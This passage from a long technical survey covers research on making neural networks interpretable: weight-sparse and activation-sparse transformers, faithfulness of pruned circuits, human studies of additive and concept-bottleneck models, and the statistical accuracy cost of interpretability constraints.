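Suppose the text so far is `print("hello`, split into the tokens `print`, `("` and `hello`. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the detector is 1 for the opening mark and 0 for the other tokens, the type is +1 for a double mark, and the query is 5. The products of query and key are 0, 5 and 0. The head raises e to each of these powers and divides by the total, which gives the opening mark 98.7 percent of the attention. The head's output is 0.987, which favours a double closing mark. With a single opening mark, the output would be −0.987.

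This circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's key and value channels to the rest of the model. The other 32 may matter for other tasks. Gao and colleagues also found that some, but not all, of the nodes keep the same meaning throughout the training text.

### Smaller circuits and less tidy ones

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense model that predicted code about equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average over the 20 tasks. Making a model of a given size sparser shrank the circuits but worsened its predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant shrank the circuits and improved the predictions.

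The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose tasks that looked simple. The other two circuits were less tidy than the string circuit. One determines whether the model closes a flat list or a nested one. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. The simplified version has seven nodes and four edges, but its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model. The researchers left out 59 other attention channels and neurons, which have another 1,217 edges.

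The bracket circuit led to a testable prediction about the whole model. The circuit averages over the tokens, so two opening brackets give 0.2 among ten tokens but only 0.02 among 100. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because nobody had selected the circuit for its behaviour on long lists.

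The third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to where the code assigns it a value, and another head later uses the name to find that place. Gao and colleagues call their account of this circuit partial. In more complex tasks, they found that several nodes often share a concept and also do other work, though less than in dense models, so sparse training reduced superposition but did not remove it.

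### Whether a pruned circuit matches the model

A circuit can perform a task without working the way the full model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained sparse transformers on simple stories and repeated the circuit search on three language tasks. On two tasks, the sparse models had clearly smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less. The circuits looked interpretable, but Drori found four signs that they did not reflect what the models were doing.

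- **The search succeeded on a nonsense task.** Drori changed a task about pronouns so that the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough to reach over 95 percent accuracy, compared with about ten for the real task. The model had no reason to have learned this behaviour, so the search must have assembled it from parts that did something else.
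- **Attention patterns disappeared.** In the full model, one head attended strongly from the last word to the name. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every word and relied on values that were large only for names.
- **Nodes changed their meaning.** One node responded to men's names in the full model and to women's names in the circuit. Another separated questions from statements only after pruning.
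- **Circuits failed on new examples.** In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori ran the search with sentences that always named one man and one woman, so choosing the gender opposite to the second name also worked. Many circuits used this shortcut and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent in such cases, so it was not using the shortcut.

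A reply to the post suggests that one cause is that a search that can switch off any combination of thousands of nodes can choose nodes whose effects happen to cancel, and so produce almost any result with a small circuit. The reply recommends testing many random or deliberately harmful combinations instead.

These results do not fully apply to the 2025 study. Drori set closed nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, but later wrote that averages might have been more faithful. Using averages would also have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Drori concludes that the search is flawed and that the results are little evidence of whether sparse training is promising. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would fail a stricter test, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant value with values from other inputs. Barez,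 Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that circuits in other models are also seldom small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour.

### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short rule can predict when a single nonzero weight matters, which requires no circuit search. The weights came from the MLPs of four models: a sparse code model by Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense story model by Drori, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. They describe Drori's sparse model as a sparse core with a dense output head, the part that converts the final list of numbers into scores for the next token. They say this design loses less predictive performance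 than making every part sparse.

For each weight, they first set it to zero and recorded where in a collection of text the predictions changed most. A language model then read these passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. To score a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere and restored it only where the rule held:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss).

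They also calculated recovery with the weight restored only where the rule did not hold, and called this the *inverse*. A rule's score is the smaller of its recovery and 1 minus its inverse. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text, because a rule that always applied would have full recovery but explain nothing.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3404. Restoring it only where the rule holds gives a loss of 2.34005, and restoring it everywhere else gives 2.34036. The recovery is 1 − 0.00005/0.0004 = 0.875, the inverse is 1 − 0.00036/0.0004 = 0.1, and the score is 0.875. For one weight in the real code model, the rule "the current token is *import* or *from*" had a recovery of 100 percent and an inverse of 0.

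The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The robust test uses ten more samples of text and requires a weight's average score to pass reliably.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Robust test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse story model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense story model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

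The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, which is higher than the robust results and matches none of these columns. The percentages also vary by up to about 30 points depending on which of four language models writes the rules, but the evaluated models rank in the same order with all four.

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Part of the gap probably arises because individual weights matter more in a sparse model. Removing one weight from a model with many more nonzero weights barely changes the loss, so chance differences between samples of text can be larger than the effect. This makes any rule harder to confirm, but it is also an obstacle to explaining a dense model weight by weight.

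The rules can show detail that a neuron's overall description leaves out. For example, one neuron in the code model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these weights matter mainly for one-digit numbers, and others for two- or three-digit numbers.

About 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the code model and 90 percent in the sparse story model have no robust explanation. Some may have a clear role that the rules cannot express, because the rules mostly test one token and its neighbours. No rule could express whether a string was still open, for example. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what the model computes with it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count zero weights as explained, and conclude that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation. By that count, a model with 99 percent zeros would be 99 percent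 explained without any analysis, although the remaining 1 percent of weights produce all its predictions.

### The compute cost and bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Some of this extra compute might be avoidable. For example, many neurons stop being active during training, and better training methods might prevent that.

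Hardware is a more lasting problem. An H100, a common AI processor, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in the general-purpose circuits that can handle scattered nonzero weights. Even with no other overhead, a program using those circuits would have to skip about 94 percent of the operations to match the speed of dense computation. Gao and colleagues found that such a program was faster only when less than 1 percent of the weights were nonzero. They consider it impossible for scattered weights to match the efficiency of dense ones even on specialised hardware, because the wiring to move each weight separately takes up chip space.

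The researchers also had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion weights in total. Training must account for all of them, because any zero weight may become nonzero at the next step. The researchers therefore do not expect to train a leading language model this way. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and to look for patterns that also occur in dense models.

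The researchers use *bridges* to try to explain an existing dense model with a sparse one. Before each attention layer and each MLP, one bridge translates the dense model's values into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. They train the bridges and the sparse model together. The loss penalises translation errors, and it also penalises differences from the dense model's predictions when a calculation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

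In one test, they gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed one channel in the sparse model to the value it would have for a single quotation mark, and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar change, intended to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. These examples show that a meaningful direction in the sparse model can correspond to one in the dense model, but not that the two models use the same circuit.

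### Limiting the number of active neurons

Activation sparsity leaves the weights dense. In *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), each MLP computes all its neurons' activations, keeps the K largest positive values and sets the rest to zero. Because only a few of the many neurons can be active for each token, training should push each neuron towards a specialised role.

The researchers trained 35 small transformers on children's stories, combining seven widths with four values of K and with no limit at all. Each model has five layers and 256 channels. The width multiplier M is the number of neurons in an MLP divided by 256. They fitted this formula to the final loss L:

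L = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015.

For M = 32 and K = 8, M^−0.038 is 0.877 and K^−0.015 is 0.969, so the predicted loss is 1.696 × 0.877 × 0.969, or about 1.44. The measured loss was 1.466. The error of about 0.025 is small compared with the loss, but it is more than half of the 0.044 or so by which the formula predicts the loss would fall if K rose from 8 to 64 at this width. The formula therefore describes the general trend better than it predicts how much a particular limit raises the loss.

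The trend is encouraging because width affects the loss more than the number of active neurons, K, does. Reducing K from 64 to 8 without changing the loss requires a model only about 2.3 times as wide. But in very wide models with a small K, many neurons are almost never active. The share was 22.9 percent with M = 64 and K = 8, so Korznikov and colleagues studied the model with M = 32 and K = 8, where it was 3.5 percent. That model has 8,192 neurons in each layer and uses eight for each token.

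To measure how interpretable the neurons were, they gave a language model the passages that activated a neuron most strongly and asked for a description. The language model then used only this description to judge which of 20 other passages activated the neuron. Ten of them did, so guessing gives a score of 0.5. The table shows the average over 100 randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Width multiplier M | Active neurons | Interpretability score |
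|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 32 | 8 | 0.866 |
| Dense, equal loss | 4 | no limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, equal width | 32 | no limit | 0.667 |
| Dense, narrowest | 1 | no limit | 0.565 |

Increasing the width alone raised the score slightly, but limiting the number of active neurons raised it much more. For instance, one neuron responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

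The dense model, which has no limit on active neurons, matches the Sparse Transformer's loss with one eighth as many neurons. The sparse model has to compute the input to all 8,192 neurons before it can select eight. Even if it skips the rest of the calculation for the inactive neurons, each of its MLPs needs about four times as many multiplications as one in the dense model. Korznikov and colleagues hope that designs that run only part of a wide layer for each token can reduce this extra computation.

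They also looked for the neurons behind individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98 percent. Eleven neurons are enough to reproduce 95 percent of that probability, and removing them reduces it to a fifth. Some respond to individual words, one responds to hunger, and others raise the scores of verbs. Across 15 more examples, the median number of neurons needed was 12, and one example did not reach 95 percent even with 50. These circuits can't be compared directly with those in the weight-sparse models, because each explains a single prediction rather than a task, and because the researchers counted only neurons and left every attention head in place.

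Because the Sparse Transformer's neurons are known, researchers can also use it to test methods that extract features from ordinary models. Korznikov and colleagues trained two such methods on one layer and measured how closely the extracted features matched the real neurons' output directions, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to imitate the layer's calculation, averaged 0.709, while a sparse autoencoder, which only reconstructs the layer's output, averaged 0.465. The features in the study of interference weights came from a transcoder, so they may also have differed from the directions the model really uses. When the researchers trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons, a direct example of superposition.

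### Activation sparsity in larger models

In larger models, activation sparsity can save compute. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) at Sakana AI and NVIDIA trained models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, using ReLU neurons and an L1 penalty on the neurons' outputs. This soft constraint lets the number of active neurons vary from token to token. A model with 1.5 billion parameters has 5,632 neurons in each MLP. On average, 911 of them were active without the penalty and fewer than 30 were active with the recommended penalty.

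Average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 49.1 to 48.8 percent in the largest model and rose from 44.6 to 44.7 percent in the model with 1 billion parameters. With new software that skips inactive neurons, the largest model processed text 20.5 percent faster, used 17 percent less energy per token and trained 21.9 percent faster.

The researchers also call the effect on the loss negligible, because the loss stayed within 2 percent of the ordinary model's at a slightly stronger penalty than they recommend. But if loss fell with compute as slowly as in the earlier example, closing a 2 percent gap would take about 1.5 times the compute.

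Cetin and colleagues examined only which tokens activated the most neurons, not whether people or language models could describe individual neurons. Fragments of web addresses activated few neurons, while words such as "formaldehyde" activated many. Their results show that activations can be made sparse at this scale with little loss of accuracy, but not that this makes the model easier to explain. A neuron that is rarely active may still respond to several unrelated things. This may be more common here than in the Sparse Transformer, since each layer has fewer neurons and processes text from the whole web instead of children's stories.

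### What each kind of sparsity limits

Suppose two successive layers have 1,000 units each, with a million possible weights between them. If only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 1,000 connections remain, few enough for someone to list. The list applies to every input, although a single input may use much of it. If the weights are dense but only ten units in each layer are active at a time, one input uses only 100 weights. But another input can activate different units and use a different 100, so a complete account of the two layers may still involve all million weights.

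Activation sparsity therefore mainly helps explain single predictions, while weight sparsity also helps describe the model as a whole. If two neurons are never active on the same input, a large weight between them has no effect. Activation sparsity leaves such interference weights in place, where they can mislead anyone who reads the weights. Weight sparsity pushes training to remove them, because every useless connection takes the place of one that could lower the loss.

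Sparse weights and sparse activations can work together. Gao and colleagues allowed at most a quarter of the values at each point in their models to be nonzero and found that this helped, but a much stricter limit gave worse predictions for circuits of the same size. They also found that sparser weights concentrated activity in the residual stream on fewer channels, without any additional limit.

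Even with sparse weights and activations, an attention head can still combine information from every earlier token. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore makes attention sparse too, after the model's ordinary training. Barez and colleagues report that this reduces the number of components through which one feature influences another, which makes those influences easier to trace.

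## Whether people understand constrained models better

Researchers usually judge constrained models by counting their terms or circuit nodes, or by asking a language model to describe their neurons. These measures take little effort, but they show only that an explanation is short or easy to put into words. Experiments with people ask participants to predict the model's output, notice its mistakes, correct it, or decide when to rely on it. Someone can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another.

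### Predicting the output

Dubey and colleagues tested SPAM, their polynomial model, on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In each experiment, 150 participants studied eight bird photographs, each with a list of the concepts, or pairs of concepts, that contributed most to the model's choice between two species. They then guessed which species the model had chosen for five new photographs, seeing only the lists.

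With seven terms per list, people guessed correctly 71 percent of the time for SPAM, 67 percent for a model without pairs, and 65 percent for an ordinary network explained by LIME, which approximates a network with a weighted sum. Chance is 50 percent. The scores exclude everyone who got the first question wrong, so they probably overstate how well a typical participant did. SPAM's lead over the model without pairs was only just significant (p = 0.038, one-sided test).

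Additive models usually show interactions as heat maps. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) replaces these with several curves per input, each labelled with the condition under which it applies. In its model of bicycle rentals, 8 a.m. adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. Twenty-five people, from novices to machine-learning experts, answered questions about how changing the hour would change the prediction. They got 54 percent right with the curves and 34 percent with an ordinary additive model's curve and heat maps. The 13 who rated themselves advanced or expert got 65 percent right with the curves and 31 percent with the ordinary model's display.

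This is a large difference, but the study did not balance the order of the two displays or which dataset went with each, so practice or an easier dataset may have contributed. The model with curves was also less accurate than the model with heat maps on 11 of 24 datasets, and more accurate on one.

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) showed twelve doctors at a German university hospital eight plots from a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The doctors judged whether statements about the plots were true and got 83 percent right, with little difference between curves and heat maps. Heat maps may have caused less trouble here than in the bicycle questions because each statement concerned a single plot, whereas the bicycle questions required people to combine several.

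The largest experiments used a much simpler model, a weighted sum. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate apartment prices with the model's help. In the first experiment, the model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. The two-input and eight-input versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly every apartment, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

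People who saw two weights predicted the model's output best, by about 0.9 standard deviations, judging from the reported test statistic. People who saw eight weights did worst, worse even than those who saw none.

### Noticing mistakes

Seeing the weights made people worse at catching the model's errors. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the weights gave estimates closer to this price than people who did not. The effect was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, which scaled the prices down to typical American levels.

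The weights showed completely and accurately how the model calculated its predictions. But the mistake arose because the model did not use the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, and people had to notice that for themselves. The researchers, however, had used the weights to work out which apartments the model would misprice. Transparency may therefore help someone looking for a model's general weaknesses more than someone judging one case at a time.

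Concepts might help more than weights because people can compare them with the input. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* with 705 people recruited online. 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and 342 judged which of two species a sparrow belonged to. The concepts included time pressure for the emails and a striped chest for the sparrows. Each person classified ten items, eight of which the model classified correctly. The table shows the percentage of items that people classified correctly.

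| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Prediction only | 81 | 79 |
| Prediction and six concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Prediction and six editable concepts | 83 | 83 |

In the email test, people did better with every kind of help than with none. In the sparrow test, only the groups that saw concepts did significantly better than unaided people. In both tests, people who saw concepts along with the prediction did not do significantly better than people who saw only the prediction.

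Seeing concepts helped people resist the model's mistakes about emails. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw concepts they could not edit were right 68 percent of the time, against 55 percent for people who saw only the prediction. Concepts did not significantly help people resist the model's mistakes about sparrows. On birds that the model got wrong, people with editable concepts were right 60 percent of the time, while the overall figures imply about 69 percent for people with no help. That gap could be chance, but it suggests that a wrong prediction can mislead people even when they can inspect and change the concepts behind it.

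### Correcting the model

Papers on concept bottlenecks often report large gains from corrections that no person made. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests "human intervention" on a model that classifies images from written captions. The researchers automatically added a concept typical of the correct class to each caption, which requires knowing the answer, and accuracy rose by 12 to 14 percentage points on the images tested. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) takes its corrections from each image's concept labels, and reports a rise from 81.7 to 87.1 percent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Such tests show what a user who always made the right correction could achieve.

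In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people correct a model's concepts. Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a bottleneck model that was correct on 70 percent of them. The seven who edited concepts were 78.6 percent accurate, and the other five were 78.0 percent accurate. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The edits mostly made the concepts more accurate but did not generally improve the model's own diagnoses. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model did not give the concepts the same weight as the clinicians did.

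They also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play Blackjack with a model's advice. Seeing concepts, such as the total value of the player's cards, raised the share of correct moves from 84.6 to 91.0 percent with an accurate model and from 78.1 to 81.4 percent with a less accurate one. Editing the concepts did not raise the share significantly further. Each group had only about 13 people.

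The sparrow experiment gives the best evidence that editing helps. People changed 33 percent of the wrong concepts and 5 percent of the right ones. They classified 88 percent of the birds correctly when they made an edit, and 79 percent when they did not. With emails, people also edited wrong concepts more often than right ones, but their accuracy did not improve.

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Leaving them out raises the sparrow group's accuracy from 83 to 86 percent, significantly above the 79 percent for people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.049). The claim that interactive concepts help people more than a prediction alone depends on this comparison, but its groups are no longer randomly assigned, and people who choose to edit may be more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out people who never edited made no difference with emails. This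 only partly answers the objection, because care may matter more when the relevant features are easy to see.

Correcting an additive model means deleting or redrawing a curve, as with the asthma term in the pneumonia model. Hegselmann and colleagues asked their doctors which of the eight plots they would keep. The researchers had deliberately included four that contradicted medical knowledge, but agreement among the doctors was only 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the repaired model would depend heavily on which doctor repaired it. Some kept doubtful plots and would have treated the predictions with caution, while others kept only plots that matched what they knew.

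### Deciding when to rely on it

A good user follows the model except when it is wrong. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better on average by accepting the model's price than by adjusting it. Yet people shown a model with two visible weights followed it no more closely than those shown a black box with eight inputs, even though in the first experiment they rated their confidence in its predictions 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale.

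*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) also found that nine senior and seven junior clinicians were more confident in their diagnoses when they used the AI assistant, but not significantly more accurate. The study tested a complete assistant, so its results don't isolate the effect of any particular constraint on a network.

Furby and colleagues suggest that editing concepts helps people calibrate their trust. The dermatology clinicians agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 66 percent of the images where they edited concepts and 82 percent of the others. The first figure is closer to the model's 70 percent accuracy, but that is useful only if the clinicians agreed when the model was right, and those who edited were hardly more accurate. They may also have edited concepts mainly when they already disagreed with the diagnosis. In Blackjack,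 editing was associated with more agreement, and Furby and colleagues suspect that some players trusted the model too much.

### Why a true explanation may not help

Long explanations are harder for people to use. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 people to identify which of an explanation's concepts appeared in a photograph. They recognised 72 percent of the concepts when there were eight and 57 percent when there were 32. Even with eight, people predicted the classifier's output correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they saw example images instead. That gain is small given how much individuals varied. These explanations described ordinary networks, but a concept bottleneck can also produce a long list of weighted concepts. The usual bottleneck for classifying birds has 112 concepts, and Bogani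 and colleagues cut theirs to six to avoid overloading people.

Dubey and colleagues likewise found that people predicted the model's choice best with seven terms and worse with ten. But shortening a model can lower its accuracy. The doctors' model used 34 inputs and 34 pairs so that people could review it in a reasonable time. Its AUC was 0.850, compared with 0.872 for a version with 714 inputs.

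The terms also have to mean something to the reader. People may disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone", but they can usually see whether a bird's chest is striped. For the sparrow test, the researchers chose photographs that showed all six features clearly and checked the labels by hand. Concepts may therefore help less with ordinary photographs, where a feature may be hidden. Doctors also had trouble reading additive models when curves jumped up and down or heat maps showed only faint differences.

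Too much detail probably also explains why people who saw the model's weights were more likely to miss the mispriced apartment. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate every price before they saw the model. Those who then saw the weights were no worse than the others at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a warning whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting the price, by about 0.35 standard deviations, when there was no warning, but made no significant difference when there was one.

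Both remedies are simple, but the researchers gave the warning for apartments they already knew were unusual. In practice, a second model would have to detect such cases. The researchers also suggest hiding the weights until a user asks for them, but they did not test this.

### Constraints without human evidence

Comparable tests with people do not appear to exist for interaction penalties, wiring from a known graph, explanation penalties, or sparse weights or activations in language models. The evidence for interaction penalties is a number calculated from the network. The cell experiments on *MDM4* tested a gene that P-NET had ranked highly, not whether biologists understood P-NET. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people reject classifiers that relied on shortcuts, but did not compare networks trained with and without an explanation penalty.

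For sparsity, *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) comes closest to testing whether people understand constrained models better. It asked crowd workers to look for visual patterns shared by two classes in image classifiers whose final layer was either dense or sparse. The hidden layers remained dense, so the study tested sparsity only in the last step of the calculation.

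In the work on sparse language models, researchers interpreted the circuits themselves and used language models to interpret the neurons. Neither approach shows whether an outsider could use the resulting explanations. One could test this by explaining the bracket-counting circuit to programmers and asking them to predict which lists the model will close incorrectly. Comparing their predictions with those of a second group, given only examples of the model's output, would show how much knowing the circuit helps.

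## Why the accuracy cost varies

The same constraint can leave accuracy intact on one dataset and greatly reduce it on another. An additive model with no interactions did as well as an ordinary network on the FICO credit records but far worse on the forest-cover data. This variation comes partly from the data and partly from the choice of comparison model.

### Two sources of error

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, study the cost without defining interpretability. They assume only that someone has sorted the possible models into readable and unreadable ones before seeing the training data, and that training must then choose a readable one. The trained model's error has two parts:

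error = approximation error + estimation error.

The *approximation error* is the error of the best permitted model. The *estimation error* is the extra error that comes from using limited data to choose a model, which partly fits the noise in that data. A constraint cannot lower the approximation error, because every model it permits was already available without it, but it usually lowers the estimation error, because a smaller set of models offers fewer ways to fit noise.

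An invented example shows how the two parts trade off. Suppose an outcome depends on ten inputs, and random noise alone gives a squared error of 1. An additive model fits ten weights, while a model that also includes the products of all 45 pairs of inputs fits 55. Leaving out the pairs adds 0.1 to the squared error, because some of them affect the outcome. In models like these, each fitted weight adds roughly the noise error divided by the number of training examples to the squared error.

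| Training examples | Additive model | Model with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 + 10/100 = 1.200 | 1 + 55/100 = 1.550 |
| 450 | 1.1 + 10/450 = 1.122 | 1 + 55/450 = 1.122 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 + 10/1,000 = 1.110 | 1 + 55/1,000 = 1.055 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 + 10/10,000 = 1.101 | 1 + 55/10,000 = 1.006 |

The constraint improves accuracy with fewer than 450 examples and reduces it with more. If the noise were four times as large, the break-even point would rise to 1,800 examples. If the pairs did not matter, the additive model would be more accurate at every sample size.

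A constraint can therefore improve predictions even if it is factually wrong, as long as it reduces the number of weights to fit. This would explain why pathway networks predicted just as well with random annotations as with real ones.

Dziugaite and colleagues also explain why constraints are less likely to help when a problem has almost no noise. Statistical theory gives upper limits on the estimation error, which depend on the number of examples m and the capacity C of the permitted models (roughly, how many different patterns of labels they can fit). The limit normally shrinks in proportion to √(C/m), but it can shrink in proportion to C/m if one of the permitted models is almost always right.

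Suppose there are 100,000 examples. The unrestricted models have a capacity of 1,000 and include a nearly perfect one, while the readable models have a capacity of 100 and do not. Ignoring constants, the upper limits on the estimation error are 0.01 for the unrestricted models and 0.03 for the readable ones. The constraint has then raised both the approximation error and the limit on the estimation error, though the actual estimation errors may be lower than these limits.

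### Many models with nearly equal accuracy

Very different models can often predict the same data almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, use it to argue that accurate simple models often exist. Their *Rashomon set* contains every model f in some large class that satisfies

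loss(f) ≤ lowest loss in the class + θ,

where the loss is measured on the training data and θ is a small tolerance. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the class that belongs to this set.

In the easiest version of the argument, the simple models are a random sample of the class. Suppose the class contains 100,000 models, of which 1 percent are accurate enough and 526 are simple. The chance that none of the simple models is accurate enough is then about 0.99 to the power 526, or 0.5 percent. If only 0.1 percent of the class is accurate enough, it takes about 5,156 simple models to make the chance that low.

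In practice, simple models are not a random sample, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge. A more realistic version of the argument replaces chance with two conditions. The first is that for every accurate model there is a simple model with similar outputs, and the second is that models with similar outputs have similar losses. If both hold, a Rashomon set large enough to contain a whole neighbourhood of functions also contains a simple model.

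The argument depends mostly on the closeness condition, which can fail. Many networks fit y = x1x2 + x3x4 well, but the best additive model predicts zero everywhere, so it is not close to any of them. A model that also allows interactions between pairs of inputs fits the function perfectly. A large Rashomon set therefore shows that an accurate simple model exists only if the chosen kind of simplicity suits the data.

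Noise is one reason to expect large Rashomon sets. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that noisy data make complicated models do worse on new examples, so analysts switch to a simpler class of models, a larger share of which are about equally good. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses this to explain why networks dominate some fields and not others. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so its label has no noise. But two people with the same records may differ in whether they commit another crime or fall ill, and no model can remove that uncertainty.

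Rudin's own example is a project, begun in 2007, to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of cables dating back to the 1880s. Boosted trees and other complicated methods did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could understand the logistic regression model, and their comments helped the researchers correct the data and improve the predictions.

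Rudin also thinks Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because the simple models of his time were too simple. Breiman compared complicated models with straight-line models and with decision trees built by a quick, imperfect procedure. An additive model can represent a risk of reoffending that falls with age and then levels off, which a straight line cannot.

Analysts can look for signs of a large Rashomon set before they search for a readable model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several kinds of algorithm. If they perform about equally well, the set is probably large. They do on the FICO data, but not on the forest data.

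### What a random seed can change

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) provide experimental evidence that training leaves much about a model undetermined. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

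Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly predicted which copies would do well on altered ones. Two copies disagreed on 16 percent of the ordinary photographs, but on 51 percent of those showing familiar objects in unusual settings. Ten copies of a network for diagnosing eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification*, meaning that models that perform equally well on the training data and the usual test can behave differently elsewhere. A constraint can then select a model that behaves better elsewhere without lowering accuracy on the usual test. The asthma pattern is different because removing it should lower accuracy on patients from the same hospitals. Removing a spurious connection therefore lowers accuracy only if the connection carries information that the other inputs lack.

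These experiments are weaker evidence about readability. All 50 copies had the same architecture and were equally hard to read, so they show only that some properties of a model can vary without reducing its accuracy. A constraint that makes an explanation slightly tidier may therefore leave accuracy unchanged, while one that makes the whole model understandable may require a much bigger change. In the BioNAS search, for example, only a strong preference for known motifs made the predictions noticeably worse.

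### Finding a readable model

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) says that accuracy and interpretability conflict only when no accurate model is interpretable. In practice, they also conflict when an accurate, interpretable model exists but nobody can find it.

Dziugaite and colleagues give an example of a function whose readable version is much harder to learn than an unreadable one. The readable version is a rule with three alternatives, such as "(fever and cough) or (asthma and smoker) or (over 80 and underweight)". Computer scientists have proved that no efficient algorithm can always find an accurate rule of this form, unless a widely doubted conjecture about computation is true.

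Any such rule can also be written as a long list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "u or v or w". With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 64,000 possible conditions. An efficient algorithm can learn which ones to include, although it may need more examples, and the resulting list may be too long to read. Both versions can make the same predictions, so requiring the short one adds only computation and leaves the approximation error unchanged.

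This is a worst case, and Rudin reports that current algorithms find accurate, sparse decision trees within seconds or minutes, even on large datasets. But Billa and colleagues found that methods that explicitly search for small models took significantly longer to train, which they called an "interpretability tax". The increase in training time is far larger for weight-sparse transformers.

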